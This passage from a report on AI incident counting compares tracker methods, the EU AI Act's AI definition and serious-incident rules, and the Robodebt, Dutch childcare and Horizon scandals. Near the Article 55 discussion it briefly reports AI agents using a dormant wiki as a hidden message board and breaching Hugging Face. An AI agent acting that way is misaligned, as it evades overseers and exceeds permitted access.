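A language model screened only the OECD entries that neither of the other trackers covered. It kept an entry if the reported harm had already happened and an AI system was part of how it came about. The model's instructions excluded spyware, ordinary malware and generic IT failures unless, according to the summary, AI was part of how they worked.

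To find duplicates, the researchers first joined records that shared a link or an identifier. They then looked for records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to decide which of those described the same incident. Later lawsuits, fines and recalls were supposed to be grouped with the original harm. The model had to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". That rule is sensible for a research dataset, but mistakes will tend to raise the total.

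Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. The trackers' own totals give a rough idea of how many records were dropped or merged. The monitor probably had around 17,000 entries at the time, so only a little over a third of them remained as separate incidents. Removing hazards would have cut about 37% of the entries. Roughly another quarter must have failed the screening, been merged with other records or described events before 2016. The other two trackers had more than 3,000 records between them, so at least a couple of hundred of those dropped out as well.

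Duplicates and hazards explain only part of the monitor's larger total. With them removed, it still supplied about two incidents for every one found in the other two trackers. Its automatic search of the world's news also finds many events that volunteers don't submit.

The pool still mixes two standards, because OECD entries had to pass a test for actual harm and records from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC did not. One of the unscreened records describes a 2023 glitch in which Snapchat's chatbot posted an unintelligible two-toned image that some users mistook for a photo of their own wall or ceiling. It is recorded as psychological harm because some users found it disconcerting.

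The researchers reached the 1,901 incidents in the paper's title by matching incidents to companies, not by judging whether the events were AI failures. Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved a provider or user of AI that was registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and 329 of those lacked a suitable company filing before or after the event. The matching also changed the mix of harms in the data. Malicious use fell from 43% of incidents to 8%, largely because many scams and deepfakes can't be traced to a named company. The share caused by the limits or failures of AI systems rose from 13% to 30%. Someone who saw only the smaller set would think malfunction was far more common than misuse, while the full set suggests the opposite.

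### One fault and three thousand victims

People who agree on what AI is and which harms matter can still disagree about how many incidents have happened. Suppose a company sells a tenant-screening program to 12 letting agencies, and a fault in the program wrongly gives 3,000 applicants an eviction record. Newspapers report the fault in March, a lawsuit in June and a settlement in November. The next year the program works properly, but three unrelated programs fail. Each is used by one agency, wrongs 20 applicants and is in the news for a few days.

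| Counting rule | First year | Second year | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident per fault | 1 | 3 | Three times as many |
| One per burst of news coverage | 3 | 3 | No change |
| One per agency using a faulty program | 12 | 3 | Down by 75% |
| One per person harmed | 3,000 | 60 | Down by 98% |

The count of faults would help an engineer looking for things to fix, but it would badly mislead anyone asking how much harm software had done to tenants, because it triples as the harm almost disappears. They would need the count of people affected.

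No tracker follows one of these rules exactly. The OECD monitor is closest to counting bursts of news. The AI Incident Database starts from the event, and its editors can file a close repeat as a variant. Atherton and McGregor also allow editors to keep one record for a whole campaign, such as a coordinated run of deepfakes, and another for a single event within it that has its own victim, date or consequences. They tell editors not to create a record for every post or target. Keeping both records helps people search the database, but the total can then include the same harm twice.

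A real case gives an even wider range of counts than the invented one. *Whose Risks Count?* includes, as one incident, a 2020 study of speech recognition software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the programs got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The count would be five if each company's product counted separately, and a very large, unknown number if each misunderstood speaker did. It could well be zero under Atherton and McGregor's current guide, because they normally class studies of a general pattern as issues rather than incidents.

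An incident adds one to a tracker's total no matter how many people it affects. *Number of People Affected*, an older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker, reports a dramatic rise in 2024 in severe incidents that each exposed more than a million people to risk. Each of these adds as much to the total as a car hitting one pedestrian. The MIT severity scale also rates incidents one at a time, so it can't capture harm that builds up over many events, such as people gradually losing work to automation.

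### What a rising total can mean

RockCyber quotes the AI Index as reporting that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, up 56.4% from the year before, and 362 in 2025. The 2024 increase implies about 149 incidents in 2023. AI systems may well have done more harm each year, but the count would also rise for several other reasons.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. If the risk to each user had stayed the same, this growth alone would have increased harm from chatbots about sevenfold.

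The kinds of incidents reported have changed too. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share that people caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to systems that lacked capability or robustness fell over that period. Around half of reported incidents now involve tools for generating images, voices or video. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from people using working software to deceive others, which is a serious problem but doesn't show that AI systems are breaking down more often.

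News coverage has grown as well. In a presentation on the monitor's data, the OECD reported that the number of AI incidents was increasing while their share of all AI-related news events stayed stable. Journalists may simply be writing more about AI. But the share would also stay stable if AI use, AI news and AI harm had all grown at about the same rate, so the data don't rule out a real increase.

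The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and privacy, and describes each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme's share can decline even as its number of reports rises, if coverage of the other themes grows faster.

A change in method can make a tracker's earlier and later totals hard to compare, and a chart may not show the change. In November 2024 the OECD monitor switched from older machine-learning methods to its current language models, and the OECD is still relabelling the older entries. The AI Index has changed its source. Our World in Data's *Number Of AI Incidents And Controversies, 2012–2021 (AI Index, 2023)* shows that the 2023 edition relied on AIAAIC, which includes incidents involving algorithms and automation, whereas the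 figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the AI Incident Database. Joining the two series would combine counts made under different rules.

The search for incidents also continues long after the year has ended. In January 2024, the cybersecurity company Surfshark downloaded the AI Incident Database's figures for 2023 and found 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents in the four quarters, a total of 123. It suggested that companies were starting to prevent incidents. Later AI Index figures imply a total of about 149, so editors seem to have added about 26 incidents for 2023 after Surfshark looked. If all of them fell in the second half, that half had 62 incidents rather than 36, compared with 87 in the first. Incidents may still have fallen, but by much less, and slow reporting explains part of the original dip at least as well as better safety does.

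Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that figures for past years keep changing. The newest year is usually the least complete, so the 2025 total of 362 will probably rise.

### A framework for more comparable counts

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations with a framework in which an analyst starts with a narrow question. The question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For chatbots and self-harm, the people at risk are US users, the exposure is a conversation in which one of them seeks support, the event is a harmful reply, and the period is a calendar year.

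The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events, *H*, and the number of opportunities for harm, *E*, in each of two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics. If that isn't possible either, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. Incident trackers mostly provide a minimum, since the true number can't be lower than the number of harms on record. If the experts can't agree, or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst gives no estimate.

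The most important quantity is the change in *H* ÷ *E*, the harm per opportunity. The framework classes a problem as "escalating" if this rate and exposure are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but the rate is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but the rate is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. A simulation then varies the estimates within their margins of error and counts how often each classification results.

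In the chatbot example, exposure tripled while harm per conversation fell by slightly less than half. The researchers class this as "mitigating", although total harm grew. They assumed the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. With those margins, the simulation gave "mitigating" 58.6% of the time, "escalating" 9.8% and no clear answer 31.6%. Improvement is therefore the most likely reading, but it is far from certain, even though OpenAI has published unusually specific figures on this topic.

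| What can distort a count | What the framework does | Does it solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| More people use AI | Estimates exposure separately | Yes, where usage data exist |
| Reporters write more about AI | Uses news-based records mainly as a minimum | Largely, if there are other data |
| A tracker's rule becomes wider | Fixes the harmful event in the question | Yes, for that question |
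| One record covers many victims | Gives each record a range for the number of harms | Partly, since the range can be very wide |
| Editors or software search better | Assumes the same method in both periods | No |

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. A tracker that always misses nine events in ten, for example, can still show whether the number is rising. This assumes that search methods stay the same, which is a serious weakness. The OECD monitor changed its method in November 2024, almost exactly between the two years in their example. Their main estimates don't depend on the monitor, so their result still holds. But an analyst who had only the monitor's entries, which rose from 8 to 77, couldn't tell how much of that rise came from the new software.

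The framework is also hard to apply to deliberate harm. Attackers don't publish how often they use AI, and nobody reports most failed attempts, so there is little data to use as a denominator. The researchers could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify fraud with cloned voices only by using a broad measure of the people who might be at risk, which they call a weak denominator because it doesn't show how many were targeted. Since deliberate misuse makes up a growing share of recorded incidents, the framework leaves out much of what the trackers contain.

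The method also doesn't produce an overall number of AI incidents, because each question has its own unit. A harmful conversation and a fatal crash are never added together, which is probably an advantage. The analyst still has to say which systems the question covers. That is easy for chatbots, which everyone agrees are AI, but for a program that calculates benefit debts, the answer depends on whose definition of AI the analyst chooses.

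## The EU AI Act: which software is AI and which harms must be reported

Editors of a tracker can choose and revise their own definition of AI, but companies that sell or use software in the European Union are bound by the one in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Software that doesn't meet that definition falls outside most of the Act, including the duty to report serious incidents, however much harm the software does.

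Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and issued the formal text that July. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements.

| Wording in Article 3(1) | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | It runs on hardware and software | No software at all |
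| "varying levels of autonomy" | It produces some output without a person controlling each step | Fully manual tools |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because of the word "may" | Nothing |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | It has a goal, which developers coded or an observer can deduce | Very little |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Its method comes from an AI technique such as machine learning | Most ordinary software |
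| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Its output is of one of these kinds | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Its output affects something | Very little |

The requirement that an AI system "infers" is the only part of the Act's definition that can exclude a payroll program. The program runs on a computer, has an objective, and produces output that moves money. Once a clerk has typed in the hours, it calculates the pay by itself, which the Commission accepts as enough autonomy.

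### Why "infers" decides most cases

Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and states that the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The payroll program is such a system because people wrote the tax table and every step of the calculation.

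The Commission reads "infers" differently from everyday English, in which someone could say that a program that calculates tax infers the tax from the salary. Article 3(1) covers a system that infers *how to* generate outputs, so whether a program qualifies depends on where its method came from, and that mostly depends on how developers built it. A spam filter qualifies because nobody wrote its rule and training software derived the pattern from emails that people had labelled "spam" or "not spam". Two programs could therefore give the same answer to every input even though only one of them is AI under the Act.

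Recital 12 also lists a second group of AI techniques, "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The Commission's example is early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which programmers encoded what doctors knew. People wrote those rules too, yet the recital excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, points out this contradiction and argues that the guidelines repeat and magnify it. The two passages can perhaps be reconciled, because an expert system combines its rules to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down for that patient, while a payroll program carries out a fixed sequence. Software with thousands of interacting rules is still hard to classify, and the Commission offers no test for it.

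Engineers wrote the rule that the 737 MAX's MCAS program followed, so it is almost certainly not an AI system under the Act, although two trackers list it as one. The exclusion also matters for government software, including the systems behind Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the Post Office's Horizon prosecutions, which the next section examines.

### The Commission's four exclusions

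The guidelines also list four groups of software that the Commission would exclude from the definition of AI. The Commission accepts that some of this software can infer "in a narrow manner", but says it has too little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust its own output.

| Group | Examples | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up weather simulations or allocates satellite bandwidth | It does not go beyond "basic data processing" |
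| Basic data processing | Database searches, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | It follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that evaluates positions by a formula | It applies predefined rules and does not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

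Few people would object to excluding spreadsheets, but excluding the chess program is harder to justify. Data Protection Report notes that the Commission excludes it for relying on rules, yet includes expert systems that also rely on rules.

The exclusions for optimisation and simple prediction have larger consequences because they cover software that learns from data. For optimisation, the Commission suggests that one sign of basic data processing is that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". It concedes that simple prediction systems "technically may be classified as relying on machine learning approaches", but excludes them because of their performance.

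The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, objected within days. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the exclusions contradict the Act. According to Recital 12, an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL reads this to mean that any one of the three is enough. But the Commission describes models that can infer without going beyond basic data processing. ICCL also calls the argument from long use "bizarre" because it thinks a method's age should be irrelevant. The formal text of July 2025 kept every passage ICCL had criticised.

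ICCL is right that a method's age shouldn't decide whether it counts as AI. Article 3(1) does not mention age, and a method that learns from data still does so after banks have used it for decades. The performance test may be worse, because applying it requires first finding out whether a simpler program would do as well, and the answer could change from one dataset to the next.

The guidelines do have some justification, though. Recital 12 calls for a line between AI and traditional software, and a trend line in a spreadsheet would be AI if learning anything at all from data were enough. Data Protection Report suggests that the Commission may have treated established methods more leniently because the Act is meant for new technologies whose risks people don't yet fully understand. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically.

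But the definition may not need to be narrow. The Commission notes that the vast majority of AI systems are not subject to any duties under the Act, because most duties depend on what people use a system for. A spreadsheet trend line could therefore be an AI system without creating duties for anyone.

### A credit score computed by logistic regression

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Lenders commonly use it to score borrowers, and insurers use it to decide whom to cover. Suppose that a bank has records of 100,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or not repaid. Its software searches for the weights that best fit those outcomes and arrives at this formula:

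*z* = −3 + 0.8*m* + 2*u* − 0.1*y*

Here *m* is the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year, *u* is the share of their credit limit in use, and *y* is the number of years at their current address. The estimated probability of default is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)).

An applicant with two missed payments, half her credit limit in use and six years at her address has *z* = −3 + 1.6 + 1 − 0.6 = −1, so *p* is about 27%. The bank refuses anyone above 20%, so she doesn't get the loan.

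There is a strong case that this score is an AI system. The weights came from data, and Recital 12 describes machine learning as "approaches that learn from data how to achieve certain objectives". The past loans are labelled examples, so the method is supervised learning, which the European Commission lists first among the AI techniques. The Commission also gives fraud detection software trained on labelled transactions as an example of an AI system, and a bank could build that software with the same formula. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and it would be strange if lawmakers had left out one of the most common ways of doing it.

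The case against treating logistic regression as AI starts with paragraph 42 of the guidelines. It excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and gives linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. A bank could read this as excluding every regression model from the Act. The bank could also argue that lenders have used logistic regression for many years, and that it is the kind of "basic statistical learning rule" that the Commission excludes under simple prediction.

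That reading has problems. Logistic regression is a model that software fits using an optimisation method, not an optimisation method itself. The Commission's examples in this passage are all programs that speed up some other calculation, such as a weather simulation, which the bank's score doesn't do. ICCL finds further support in paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts improvements in a system's computational performance with changes to its "decision making models", and a credit score is a model for making decisions. The Commission's examples of simple prediction are mostly plain averages, and a credit score that predicted the average default rate would give every applicant the same number.

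The better reading is that the score is an AI system, but a bank that disagreed could cite a paragraph of official guidance. The bank makes the first judgement about its own software, and it would have a financial motive to disagree, since fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Data Protection Report advises companies to check whether a tool's use is on the high-risk list before spending time on the definition.

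If the bank's credit officers had picked the same four numbers from experience, the program would refuse the same people, but Recital 12 would probably exclude it from the Act's definition of AI because people had written the rule. Neither the refused applicant nor a journalist nor a tracker's editor could tell which kind of program had scored her.

The guidelines aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, and it hasn't yet interpreted the definition in Article 3(1). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, knew of two cases in May 2026, both from Bulgaria and centred on Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) concerns automatically generated phone bills. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25,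 DZI* describes a dispute between insurers in which a court expert used calculation software, and the Bulgarian court asks whether that software is a high-risk AI system. The Court of Justice could answer without interpreting the definition, because the relevant high-risk entry covers tools for judicial authorities, and a court expert isn't a judicial authority.

Data protection law avoids the difficulty. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule depends on automation, so the Court did not have to decide whether AI had produced the score.

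### Which systems are high-risk

The reporting duty in Article 73 covers an AI system only if it is high-risk. A system can be high-risk under either Annex III or Annex I. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Annex I lists product laws, and an AI system is high-risk under these if it is a covered product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment.

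The credit entry in Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current Act). A bank could therefore run two logistic regressions on the same customers, one for credit and one for fraud, and only the credit score would be high-risk. Yet the Commission's guidelines recognise the fraud score as AI more clearly than the credit score.

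The reporting duty in Article 73 does not cover some products whose AI is high-risk. These products, listed in Section B of Annex I, have their own safety regimes and include aircraft and cars. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved machinery to the same section and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A crash like those of the 737 MAX would not have to be reported under Article 73 even if MCAS had been a neural network.

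### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it results in one of four outcomes, whether the link is direct or indirect:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

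Near misses do not count, because the harm must have happened. The Act's wording resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident but omits labour rights, intellectual property and harm to communities.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains these terms in the most detail. The consultation on it closed in November 2025, according to the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

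Under the draft, serious harm to health includes an illness or injury that puts someone in hospital, and a psychological disease that stops someone from carrying on significant life activities. Damage to property must prevent its intended use and should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The infrastructure test is much harder to meet because the disruption must be irreversible. A disruption is irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt or essential records are lost for good. A national power cut that engineers fixed within a day would probably not count unless it also killed or seriously injured someone.

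The draft limits reporting most for infringements of fundamental rights. Article 3(49) does not require these infringements to be serious, but the Commission would limit reports to those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. That aim is sensible, but the article contains no scale requirement. The requirement also favours industries made up of many small firms. A large lender that wrongly excludes 10,000 people would have to report it, while a hundred small lenders that each exclude 100 might not have to report at all.

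### Direct and indirect causes

The European Commission proposes a test much like the AI Incident Database's but-for test. The cause can be indirect, and the draft gives four examples:

- An AI system misreads a medical image, and a doctor relies on it and harms the patient.
- A credit scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and a lender refuses the loan.
- An AI system classifies a patient as low-risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.
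- A recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who are left.

In each example, a person or organisation acts between the AI system's output and the harm. If such cases were excluded, the reporting rules would not cover most harm from software that gives advice. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME, 2025), a trade body, rejected the examples and warned that the recruitment case could overlap with employment and anti-discrimination law.

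The loan example resembles the case of the applicant with the 27% score. Suppose one of her two missed payments belonged to somebody else with a similar name. With the right record, *z* would have been −1.8 and *p* about 14%, and she would have got the loan, so the wrong score caused the refusal. The formula worked as designed, but the draft lists "misclassifications" as an example of an incident, which probably covers a wrong score from a false record. If a bank clerk had mistyped the number, the refusal might not count, because the Commission would exclude harm that results from users' unexpected errors.

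Even with the causal link established, the bank would probably not have to report her case, because the refusal didn't harm her health or property, and a single refusal doesn't interfere with rights on a large scale. The Commission's example illustrates only causation, but a compliance officer could easily conclude from it that a single wrongly refused loan is a serious incident.

If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires companies to report only infringements of fundamental rights. They report patients' injuries and deaths under the separate rules for medical devices. Software that reads scans is normally a medical device, so the harm to the patient in the first example would usually be counted in a different set of statistics.

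### Who reports, and how quickly

The duty to report falls mainly on the provider, the company that developed the system or put its name on it. It must notify the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where the incident happened. As RGPD's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* sets out, the provider must do so as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The latest dates run from when it becomes aware of the incident:

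- 15 days in ordinary cases;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states.

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. If a business that uses someone else's system identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider and then the authority. A bank that built its own credit-scoring system is both provider and user.

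The table shows the result of each test for four events in which a bank wrongs its customers, assuming the high-risk rules are in force.

| Event | AI system? | High-risk? | Listed harm? | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned credit score wrongly rejects one applicant | Probably | Yes | Probably not | No |
| A learned credit score rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods | Probably | Yes | Yes, under the draft | Yes |
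| A learned fraud score blocks the accounts of everyone in those neighbourhoods | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| A scoring formula written by credit officers rejects everyone from those neighbourhoods | Probably not | No | Probably | No |

Three of the four events harm whole neighbourhoods, but only one of those three leads to a report. An official count of serious incidents could therefore fall because banks had gone back to handwritten formulas, even though the people they turned away were no better off.

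### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A separate duty covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots and AI agents run on. For these models, the Act sets a numerical threshold instead of listing uses. It presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Fitting the bank's credit score might take around 10^10, so the threshold is about a million billion times higher.

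Article 55 requires these providers to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The article does not specify a number of days. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and other developers signed in 2025, sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days, according to Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*.

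Nobody disputes that these models are AI, so the harm test mostly decides which incidents must be reported. It can exclude events that greatly worry researchers. Hennis argues that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' use of a dormant German wiki as a message board in 2026, because nobody suffered any of the four harms. OpenAI did notify the EU of its agents' breach of Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

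### What applies now

The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Steptoe notes that the regulation did not suspend the duties already in force for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
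| Article 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and duties for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and duties for AI in the products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The third and fourth rows are hard to reconcile. The European Parliament and Council postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 isn't in that chapter, so the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. The Act is most naturally read as giving Article 73 no systems to apply to until December 2027, and Hennis also treats the high-risk duties as not yet applicable. A researcher who counted Article 73 reports for 2026 should expect to find almost none, even if AI systems used by banks, employers and benefits offices caused serious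 harm that year.

Many older systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the rules cover a system already on the market or in service by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank that introduces its credit score in November 2027 could keep it outside the rules indefinitely, while a rival that introduces the same formula a month later would have to report serious incidents. Banks usually re-estimate the weights in their formulas as new loans come in, and the amending regulation doesn't settle whether that counts as a significant design change.

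## Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the Post Office's Horizon software

Since 1999, public bodies in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands have relied on software to pursue roughly 400,000 people for debts that were false, inflated or unlawful. All three cases led to official inquiries, and one brought down a government. The programs differed greatly in how much they inferred. Britain's Horizon kept accounts, Australia's Robodebt applied one formula to everyone, and the Dutch tax authority's risk model seems to have learned some of its rules from data.

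### Horizon

Independent postmasters run most British post offices under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, according to *Post Office ‘Horizon’ Cases* by the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. If a postmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as a loss and held the postmaster liable.

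A software fault could make Horizon show a loss when no money was missing. If a customer paid in £200 and a fault recorded the deposit twice, Horizon would calculate that the till should hold £400 from that customer. The till would hold only £200, so the accounts would show a £200 loss.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that bugs in Horizon produced "illusory" losses. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the 1999 launch that this could happen, and postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they received the system. Some Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, but the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

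From 2000 to 2013 the Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing and arguing that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 were convicted. The Post Office held many thousands more responsible for losses that weren't real. By mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Some had lost only tens of pounds, while others had gone to prison or become bankrupt. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of the scandal.

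About 555 claimants sued the Post Office and won. The court found Horizon "not remotely robust", a phrase quoted in *What went wrong with Horizon* (2021) on Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London.

The Post Office inquiry has not finished explaining who was responsible. Its first volume covers the victims' suffering and compensation, and leaves most of the evidence about individuals' conduct for later. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes were still some months from being ready.

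### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, calculates benefits from what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office holds yearly totals. Robodebt, which the government introduced in 2015 to recover overpayments, compared the two sets of records. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* explains that the scheme relied on "income averaging", which divides a person's income evenly across the period. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported, the system calculated a debt.

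A hypothetical benefit shows the error. It pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the claimant earns above $100 in that fortnight. Ana earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. She correctly receives 13 × $500, or $6,500.

The tax office's figure for Ana's year is $26,000, and the software divides this by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that income should receive only

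$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50.

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, which comes to $5,850 over 13 fortnights. Ana owes nothing.

Suppose Ben earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the same year and hid it while claiming benefits for 13 of them. He does owe $5,850. His yearly income and total benefit are identical to Ana's, so no program could tell them apart from those two numbers, but their payslips would show the difference.

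Centrelink left people to find those payslips themselves. In 2017 Australia's acting ombudsman found that the system "effectively shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" to the individual, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). The payslips could be years old. One retail worker in the news reports had claimed benefits from 2011 to 2014 and faced a $24,000 debt from October 2016. The ombudsman also found that nobody had modelled how many debts the system would overstate, according to a report held by the AI Incident Database.

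Under Robodebt, the Australian government wrongly recovered A$751 million from 381,000 people, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*. The government later admitted that the scheme was unlawful, and a court approved a settlement of A$1.8 billion.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023 and called the scheme "amateurish, rushed and disastrous" (quoted by the University of Wollongong). The commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), starts with attitudes to welfare rather than software. It contrasts a willingness to support people who need an income with a view of them as a drag on the national economy.

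### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits. In 2013 it adopted a "risk classification model" that scored claims by how likely they were to be wrong or fraudulent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as partly self-learning, meaning that it adjusted its own rules based on past cases. Officials then checked the claims with the highest scores, according to EU Law Enforcement's *The Dutch benefits scandal* (2021).

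Nationality was one of the risk factors, so two parents with otherwise identical claims could get different scores because one wasn't Dutch. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) calls this racial profiling in the design of the system. According to Amnesty, officials reviewing a high-scoring claim had no information about why it had scored highly, which made it hard to notice a bad reason.

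Bouwmeester (2023) reports in *System failure in the digital welfare state* that the tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. Many fell into severe financial and emotional distress. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the handling of the benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee criticised lawmakers and the courts as well as tax officials. All three had accepted a strict reading of the law under which parents could have to repay the whole benefit because of a small mistake. The government resigned in January 2021.

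The model can't have selected every victim. A Politico report in the AI Incident Database's file on the case opens with Chermaine Leysner, who received the tax authority's letter demanding repayment of her benefits since 2008 in 2012, a year before the authority adopted the model. It is unclear how many of the 26,000 victims the model selected, and most accounts give only the total.

### Which of the three count as AI

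The next table applies the definitions from the previous two sections to the software. The numbers of people are not strictly comparable, because the first is the number of eligible claimants, the second of people who paid, and the third of people treated as frauds.

| System | What it worked out | People harmed | AI under the AI Incident Database's current guide? | AI under the EU Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
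| Horizon | The cash and stock a branch should hold | About 10,000 | No | No |
| Robodebt | Fortnightly income, from a yearly total | 381,000 | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| Dutch risk model | Which claims were suspicious | About 26,000 | Yes | Probably |

Horizon meets neither definition, because people don't commonly associate bookkeeping with human intelligence and programmers wrote the software's rules. Robodebt is only slightly harder to classify. It estimated fortnightly income by dividing yearly income by 26, but people chose that formula, so the Act's exclusion for human-written rules covers it. Atherton and McGregor require an AI capability to be present, and this division hardly counts as one. A supporter of counting Robodebt could cite "the automation of a consequential decision", which the guide lists as a way AI can be implicated in harm, but the capability requirement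 would still apply.

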